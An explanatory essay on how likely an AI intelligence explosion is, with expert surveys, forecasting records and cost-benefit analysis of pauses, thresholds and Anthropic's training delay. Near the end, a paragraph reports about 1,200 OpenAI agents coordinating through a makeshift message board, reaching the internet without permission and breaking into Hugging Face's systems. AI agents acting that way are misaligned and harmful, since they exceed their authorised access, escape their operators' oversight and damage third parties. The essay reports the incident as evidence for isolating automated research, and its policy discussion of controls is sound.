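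A second argument against an explosion helps the sceptic only if it could be right when the first is wrong. Two independent arguments that are each 90 per cent likely to be sound have a 1 per cent chance of both failing, which would reduce the sceptic's probability of an explosion from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent. But many of these arguments share the premise that AI researchers will need experiments in roughly the way human researchers do. If a shared premise has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the arguments have at least a 5 per cent chance of failing together, and the sceptic can't get the probability of an explosion below 1 per cent.

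### Lists of obstacles and lists of routes

People often reach an extreme probability by multiplying, but even someone who knows nothing about the subject can get a very low or a very high figure this way. Suppose an explosion has to overcome five independent obstacles, with an even chance of overcoming each. The chance of overcoming all five is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. If there are instead five independent routes to an explosion, each with an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 97 per cent.

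Both calculations assume that the chances are independent. Suppose instead that AI researchers are equally likely to be very good or very bad at getting round difficulties. If they are very good, they have a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each obstacle, and if they are very bad, a 10 per cent chance. The overall chance of overcoming any one obstacle is still 50 per cent, but the chance of overcoming all five is now 30 per cent. The same change lowers the chance that at least one of the five routes works to 70 per cent.

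| | Independent | Strongly linked | All succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five obstacles overcome | 3% | 30% | 50% |
| At least one of five routes works | 97% | 70% | 50% |

The obstacles in AI research seem to be linked. Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. If each had an independent even chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all four would be about 6 per cent. But a better way of learning from small experiments would save both compute and time, so anyone who had overcome one of those two limits would be more likely to overcome the other. The routes to an intelligence explosion are linked too, because most of them would fail if AI never became good at choosing which ideas to pursue.

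Overcoming one obstacle can also make another harder to overcome. Chips that run AI researchers aren't available for experiments, so easing a shortage of researchers may worsen a shortage of computing power for experiments. The chance of overcoming both obstacles is then lower than the product of their separate chances.

It's better to estimate each item's chance *given* that the earlier ones have gone well, and to check that the item belongs on the list. Long training runs don't belong on a list of obstacles that have to be overcome, because they only cause delay, and new chip plants are too slow to count as a route to an explosion within months.

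### Who has to prove what

Some sceptics argue that nobody can foresee such things and that people who predict something extraordinary have to prove it, rather than offering a low probability. The economist Tyler Cowen makes the best-known case for this view in his 2023 essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He was writing about whether AI might destroy humanity, but the same reasoning would apply to an intelligence explosion.

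Cowen observes that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He thinks people who argue at length about the danger talk themselves into an illusion of predictability. In an interview that May, he said the worriers needed to make a more convincing case (summarised in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

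The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, but nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't justify putting the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, because the items aren't equally likely and their number depends on how finely we divide them.

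Many different stories about the future would count as an intelligence explosion, so one can be far more likely than any single detailed story, which Cowen is right to call unlikely. Any particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a chance of 1 in 1,024, but the chance of at least four heads is 83 per cent. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* adds that a technology's immediate effects can be clear even when its long-term effects are not. An engineer can tell that a reactor design might melt down without foreseeing the future of nuclear power.

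Alexander is wrong, or at least too quick, to say that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50 per cent. The probability depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the options are an explosion or no explosion, each gets a half, but if they are an explosion, a mild acceleration or a slowdown, each gets a third. Alexander himself makes this objection to the list of a hundred scenarios. He does say that people who give any other number should make a specific case for it, and in practice nobody is totally uncertain about AI research.

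A criminal court needs a burden of proof because it has to reach a verdict, and it acquits if the evidence is too weak. Judging how likely an intelligence explosion is doesn't require a verdict, so weak evidence doesn't make either "it will happen" or "it won't" the default answer. Good needed an argument for "unquestionably", and a sceptic who says "practically impossible" needs one too. Somebody who only says "I don't know" has less to justify, but can't then treat the chance as negligible.

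### Ranges or single numbers

Nobody knows the inputs to these calculations precisely. In the first worked example, suppose the chance that the argument is sound lies between 80 and 95 per cent, and the chance of an explosion if it isn't lies between 5 and 40 per cent. The result could then be anything from 0.3 to 8 per cent, so "about 2 per cent" is far too precise.

Philosophers call a range of this kind an imprecise credence. The case for using one is that a single number can't distinguish between balanced evidence and no evidence. If a coin had landed heads about half the time in a thousand tosses, you would give it a 50 per cent chance of heads on the next toss. You might also say 50 per cent for a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, but only because you had to give a number. A narrow range for the first coin and a wide one for the second would show the difference in evidence.

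In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue against giving a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Applied to an intelligence explosion, the first bet loses you $10 if an explosion happens and wins you $15 if it doesn't. The second wins you $15 if it happens and loses you $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a single probability will always want at least one of them, because the first is worth taking below 60 per cent and the second above 40. But for someone whose probability is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, neither bet is clearly good, so they could refuse the first and then the second and miss the guaranteed $5.

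Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. That works when both bets are known from the start, but people often face real choices one at a time. Wide ranges also make forecasters hard to judge, because someone who says "between 1 and 90 per cent" can hardly ever turn out to be wrong.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. People who have to make a decision still have to use them. A reasonable compromise is to publish a central number for scoring and betting, together with the range and the assumption that accounts for most of its width. For an intelligence explosion, that assumption would usually be either the returns to research or how far thinking can replace experiments.

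### What AI researchers believe

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey to include questions about an intelligence explosion, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each question went to only a fraction of them. The most direct one, as published by AI Impacts, presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within less than five years. Respondents then judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct.

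In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 9 per cent of the 299 people who answered the question chose "quite likely" (81 to 100 per cent), 20 per cent chose "likely" (61 to 80 per cent) and 24 per cent chose about an even chance (41 to 60 per cent). So roughly half put the probability at 41 per cent or more.

The question is broader than the one that matters here, because it covers all technology, where progress is harder to speed up than in AI software alone. It is also conditional on AI doing nearly all the research, and an argument can be "broadly correct" about what *could* happen even if it doesn't. Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. In the journal version of the same survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the form of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad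 as human extinction.

More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the participants included eleven current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, which does the same faster and better, so that abilities grow exponentially and the process eventually no longer needs people. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

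This doesn't mean that 80 per cent of AI researchers expect an explosion. Someone can call a risk severe and still think it improbable, and participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews. The definition also sets no timescale, so a participant could accept it and expect the process to take decades. The sample wasn't random either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had worked on related topics, and found ten of the final 25 through recommendations and professional contacts.

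They also found that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's account of a meeting on AI safety that October, attributes this caution to the "AI winters", when the field had earned a bad reputation by promising too much. Company researchers have seen recent progress at first hand, but people who expect such automation are more likely to take these jobs, and their employers gain from optimism. Both groups may therefore be biased, in opposite directions.

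The support of well-known researchers doesn't settle the question either. The 22 people who signed the paper by Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They conclude that an explosion is possible, on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, which a person might hold whether they put the probability of an explosion at 5 per cent or 90.

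Some prominent forecasters have changed their minds since METR's report on Anthropic. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI would improve without a sudden jump, now thinks very rapid progress is close and that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. These changes of view are some evidence, but they aren't independent, because both men were reacting to the same report.

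### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting dates for machine superintelligence for sixty years, and every date that has passed was wrong, including Good's and Yudkowsky's. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this among four misses in the five predictions it has settled. That ratio means little, because the collection is small and covers only the most prominent claims. In another of the misses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so he was more wrong about the date than about the trend.

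Forecasts of what AI would be able to do within a year or two have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Some came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

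| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
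| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the panel, so typical forecasts for the first two rows were even further off. AI researchers made the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

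Other checks are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6. The only clear miss was on a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd adds that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

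*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, has come closer to what happened than most forecasts. The AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the length of coding task AI could handle had grown at between 0.66 and 1.04 times the expected pace, depending on the version of the forecast. Todd puts overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. But only the part of the scenario before the explosion can be checked so far. A forecaster could get 2025 and 2026 right by extending a trend and still be wrong about what happens when AI does all the research.

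The recent underestimates aren't independent either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so results in mathematics, programming and revenue all exceeded forecasts. Dozens of underestimates may therefore reflect only one or two surprises.

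A surprise of this kind should still count against the reasoning that produced the bad forecasts. If the sceptic in the first worked example relied on the same intuitions as people who expected AI to slow down by 2026, the chance that the sceptic's argument is sound might fall from 90 to 70 per cent, and the result would rise from 2 to 6 per cent. If the believer relied on the same reasoning as people who announced dates that have passed, the chance that the believer's argument is sound might fall from 50 to 30 per cent, and the result would fall from 55 to 37 per cent. The size of each cut is a matter of judgement, but it should be small for an argument such as the one about scarce compute for experiments, which involves no prediction about when AI would pass a mathematics test.

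## How to act while the question is open

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do about an intelligence explosion before anyone knows whether one will happen, and carrying on as usual is one option. The right choice depends on how likely an explosion is, how much harm each measure would prevent, and what drawbacks it has. People who give very different probabilities can therefore still agree on some measures.

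### When preparing is worth the cost

Suppose a government could spend $2 billion on inspectors, reporting rules and emergency plans. Without this programme, an intelligence explosion would do $1 trillion of harm; with it, the harm would be a tenth smaller. These numbers are invented, but $1 trillion is only about 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. The table gives the total cost in each case, in billions of dollars.

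| | An explosion happens | No explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 902 | 2 |
| Don't prepare | 1,000 | 0 |

Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of an explosion times the harm prevented exceeds the cost. A $2 billion programme that would prevent $100 billion of harm in an explosion is therefore worth funding if the probability is above 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm. At 1 per cent it prevents only $1 billion, so the government should not fund it.

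Suppose the government could also slow down AI development, which would cost $200 billion in delayed benefits and prevent half the harm. Slowing down would be worth the cost only if the probability of that harm were above 40 per cent.

| Probability of an explosion | Net gain from preparing | Net gain from slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$1 billion | −$195 billion |
| 2% | 0 | −$190 billion |
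| 10% | +$8 billion | −$150 billion |
| 40% | +$38 billion | 0 |
| 55% | +$53 billion | +$75 billion |

The sceptic in the earlier worked example, who ended up at about 2 per cent, wouldn't care either way about the cheap programme and would firmly oppose the slowdown. The believer at 55 per cent would favour either. (The two gains don't simply add up, because a slowdown leaves less harm for the inspectors to prevent.)

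The result depends as much on how well a measure works as on the probability of an explosion. If the cheap programme prevented 1 per cent of the harm instead of 10, the chance of an explosion would have to be 20 per cent for the programme to pay for itself. People argue far more about the probability than about the effectiveness of the measures.

### When tiny probabilities take over

The same rule can give absurd results when the possible harm is vast. Suppose we value humanity's future at a quadrillion dollars, and a stranger asks for $900 million and promises, without evidence, to prevent our extinction. If we think the promise has even a one in a million chance of being true, then by this rule we should pay. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and many people think arguments about AI risk work the same way.

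The objection is a good one against anyone who argues only from the possibility that every argument against an explosion is mistaken. A one-in-a-billion probability based on no particular evidence is little more than a guess, and an equally small chance that the precautions themselves cause a disaster could cancel it out.

The Pascal's mugging objection doesn't apply to the example above, where the harm is large but ordinary and the decision changes at a probability of 2 per cent. Households insure against fires that have well under a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and people don't generally regard that as a mugging. But a non-negligible probability of an explosion doesn't justify every measure against it. The objection would apply to a rule that lowered the risk by one in a billion, even if an explosion were more likely than not.

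### Four approaches

| Approach | Cost now | When it takes effect | If an explosion comes | If none comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for clear evidence | None | After the acceleration is obvious | Action may come too late | Nothing lost |
| Act at thresholds agreed in advance | Measurement and negotiation | When a measure crosses the line | Works if the line is low enough and the response quick | A false alarm may cause a needless slowdown |
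| Slow development now | Delayed benefits, and perhaps a lost lead | Immediately | Buys time, if rivals slow down too | The benefits arrive late for no reason |
| Build general resilience | Moderate | Gradually, over years | Helps, but may not be enough | Most of the money is still well spent |

Waiting would be sensible if the evidence were sure to arrive in time. In the example, with a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, the expected total cost is $250 billion for slowing down immediately and $100 billion for never slowing down. If a government could wait until it knew whether an explosion was coming, and slow down only if one was, with the same benefit as slowing down now, the expected cost would be $70 billion. If the evidence came too late half the time, it would be $85 billion.

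So it's worth paying to find out sooner. Raising the chance of finding out in time from 10 to 60 per cent would save an expected $15 billion, several times what the inspectors cost. The research organisation RAND recommends something similar for the United States, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). RAND thinks that nobody can yet tell which course is best and that the government should spend money now to keep its options open.

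Thresholds let people argue about the response before a crisis. They work only if the measure is reliable, and the measures available now are rough. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a rule that took effect at 2.0 could apply or not depending on who did the analysis. One way to reduce this problem is to attach less burdensome responses, such as extra inspections, to a low threshold and more burdensome ones to a higher threshold.

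The response also has to be quick. If it takes six months to organise and progress is running at twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress happens in the meantime. At ten times the old pace, it would be five years' worth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and favour measures that help society absorb many kinds of shock. They also warn that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. Their approach is appealing because measures such as better defences against hackers are useful whether or not an explosion happens. The drawback is that an explosion would leave little time for a society that takes years to adapt.

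Even so, Narayanan supports one restriction aimed at self-improvement. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he predicts that people will keep the parts of research that are hard to specify as tasks, even if AI does everything else. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks regulators should focus on the closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, rather than on how much compute a company uses. Banning the closed loop seems worthwhile, because it would give up very little if he is right that research will need people anyway, and it could matter a great deal if he is wrong.

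A government that can't agree on a probability can still compare policies across several possible futures. The UK Government Office for Science published five for this purpose in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It built them by combining six important uncertainties about AI, and left out new policies so that officials could test their own. A policy that works tolerably in all five is attractive even to people who disagree about which is likely. But to decide how much to spend on a policy that helps in only one, they need to estimate how probable that future is.

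### The argument that the window may close

The most prominent case against waiting is a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, whose signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close." Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

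AI companies use their best systems internally first, so an explosion could start without outsiders noticing. Laws, institutions and physical safeguards can take years to set up. Some dangers can also grow faster than the defences against them. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

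Chan and colleagues also estimate how soon the time to act might run out. Studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research. If returns stayed at that level after full automation, and nothing else held progress back, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If a legislature started work on the day of full automation and took eighteen months to pass a law, the industry would by then be making a year's progress every five weeks.

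The estimate could easily be wrong. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range extends below one. The calculation leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, and the historical returns may be overestimated because compute was growing at the same time. But a government that waits for a better estimate risks the delay the paper warns about, so the uncertainty is more a reason to prepare cheaply than to do nothing.

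Their proposals fall into three groups:

- **Finding out what is happening.** Companies would report standard figures on how much research AI does and how fast it progresses. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.
- **Controlling the pace.** Governments would prepare limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and tools for checking that other countries keep to an agreement.
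- **Coping with the effects.** Governments would write emergency plans, pay for better medical defences, and make sure that their own use of AI respects the law.

The proposals in the first group look worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because they cost little and would help establish how likely one is. Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover the use of AI inside the companies or don't specify what to report.

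Limits on pace are harder to justify in advance, and Chan and colleagues admit that a government could abuse them by slowing every company except a favoured one. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's own warnings seriously but raises a related worry that people could use them as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

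Chan and colleagues want automated research to take place on secure networks with no outside connection. This is one of the stricter proposals, and there is already evidence for it. Earlier in 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to do security tests separately coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September. The case for isolation doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since the break-in happened without one.

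### Preparations that can't be left until later

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that we should prepare for more than the problem of making AI do what we want. Some people who expect superintelligence think only that problem matters, because if we solve it, the AI will solve our other problems, and if we don't, nothing else will help. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to bring perhaps a century of technological progress within a few years. We could then have to make decisions in quick succession about new weapons, attempts by small groups to seize power, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space.

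They accept that people can leave some of these problems to a well-behaved superintelligence, but not all of them, because some may arrive before it does. For example, AI good enough to help design a dangerous virus might exist a year before AI that anyone would trust to run the response.

An opportunity may also close early. Two countries might agree today to share the benefits of superintelligence, because neither knows which will build it first. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that what we do now can affect when and how people use superintelligent advice. An official who has never worked with an AI adviser may not trust one in an emergency, or may trust it far too much.

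This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants to postpone everything, but it doesn't show that every item on the list deserves attention now. Rules for digital minds written in 2026 may rest on misunderstandings that would be obvious in 2030, and bad rules can be hard to remove. Starting early makes the most sense for things that take a long time to build, such as vaccine factories, and for agreements that will be harder to reach later.

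### What Anthropic's delay achieved

At least one AI company has begun to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were mainly to protect the model from theft and to make it behave more reliably. No security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

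Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's analysis, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Every two or three weeks of delay gains about one day because Anthropic's other research continues.

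Anthropic is also experimenting with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for these measures are larger:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
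|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of the future, not a measurement. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer pause than Anthropic does, so it has some reason to find small delays inadequate. Still, the comparison between the measures makes sense in terms of generation time, because a delay to one training run happens once, while a waiting period lengthens every round of the loop. If a round takes 90 days, waiting 14 days makes it about 16 per cent longer. If AI later cut the round to seven days, the same wait would make it three times as long. A waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect when progress would otherwise be fastest. Companies can keep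 using the previous model while they wait, which weakens the effect somewhat.

The delay has also shown how hard it is to check a voluntary slowdown. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which would be a real sacrifice. People outside the company can't tell whether the slowdown is real, and a rival would have even more reason to doubt it.

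Nobody in this dispute thinks six weeks is enough. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as he could. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano also wants a pause until safety and security are much better. The case for a long pause depends heavily on a high probability of disaster and on China's willingness to agree, neither of which is needed to justify a waiting period with few drawbacks.

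### Whether the answer matters

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near and whether to slow down to prevent it. He thinks this may be the wrong debate, because fast but ordinary progress would raise much the same problems.

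A simple example supports him. Suppose a dangerous ability is four years away at the old pace, and a defence takes three years to build. If progress doubles in speed, which METR thinks has already happened at Anthropic, the ability arrives after two years, a year before the defence is ready. Society can therefore fall behind without an intelligence explosion. Someone who wants better security at hospitals and power companies, or help for people who lose their jobs, doesn't need to settle first whether an explosion can be ruled out.

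Some decisions do depend on the answer, though. With a doubled pace, the government in this example could solve its problem by starting a year earlier. With a tenfold pace, the ability would arrive in less than five months, and only a defence that was mostly finished beforehand would help. These are the main choices that an explosion would change:

- **Whether to learn from mistakes.** Regulators usually wait for accidents and then write better rules. That works if the next system is only slightly more powerful than the last.
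- **Whether to give officials emergency powers in advance.** Such powers are open to abuse, and they are hard to justify if a legislature will have time to debate each step.
- **How much a small lead is worth.** A country a few months behind can tolerate the gap at today's pace. If it expects an explosion, it may take dangerous risks to close it.
- **Whether to restrict AI research by AI.** A limit on the feedback loop has much less point if the loop is weak.

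Smith is therefore right about most of the everyday work of making AI safe, but he is wrong if he means that governments can ignore the question when deciding on pauses, treaties and emergency powers.

### What to watch

| Indicator | What a change would justify |
|---|---|
| How long AI software takes to double in efficiency on a fixed amount of compute | Shorter and shorter doublings would support a speed limit, and longer and longer ones would support lifting it |
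| How much compute weaker and stronger AI systems need to solve the same research problem | If the stronger ones need far less, the shortage of compute offers little protection. If they need as much, an expensive slowdown is harder to defend |
| Which research tasks still need people | As the last few disappear, governments should already have inspectors at work and a tested way to pause research |
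| The generation time | If it falls sharply, a mandatory waiting period becomes more valuable, and officials have less time to respond to anything else |
| Serious incidents involving AI systems inside the companies | More of them would justify stricter isolation, whether or not progress is speeding up |

The first two bear most directly on whether an explosion is possible, and companies publish the least about them. To estimate the returns to research, Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that companies won't publish such figures voluntarily, but they could give them to a government or an auditor in confidence.

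Other figures are easier to get but also easier to misread. Smith cites an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. This rising cost is some evidence against an explosion. As with transistors, though, it should lower the probability substantially only if it rises faster than AI makes research cheaper.

Whoever chooses the indicators should also expect companies to adjust to them. If a rule applies once AI does half the research, a company can avoid it by describing more of the work as human. An auditor who sees the raw records can catch this more easily than one who receives only the final percentage.
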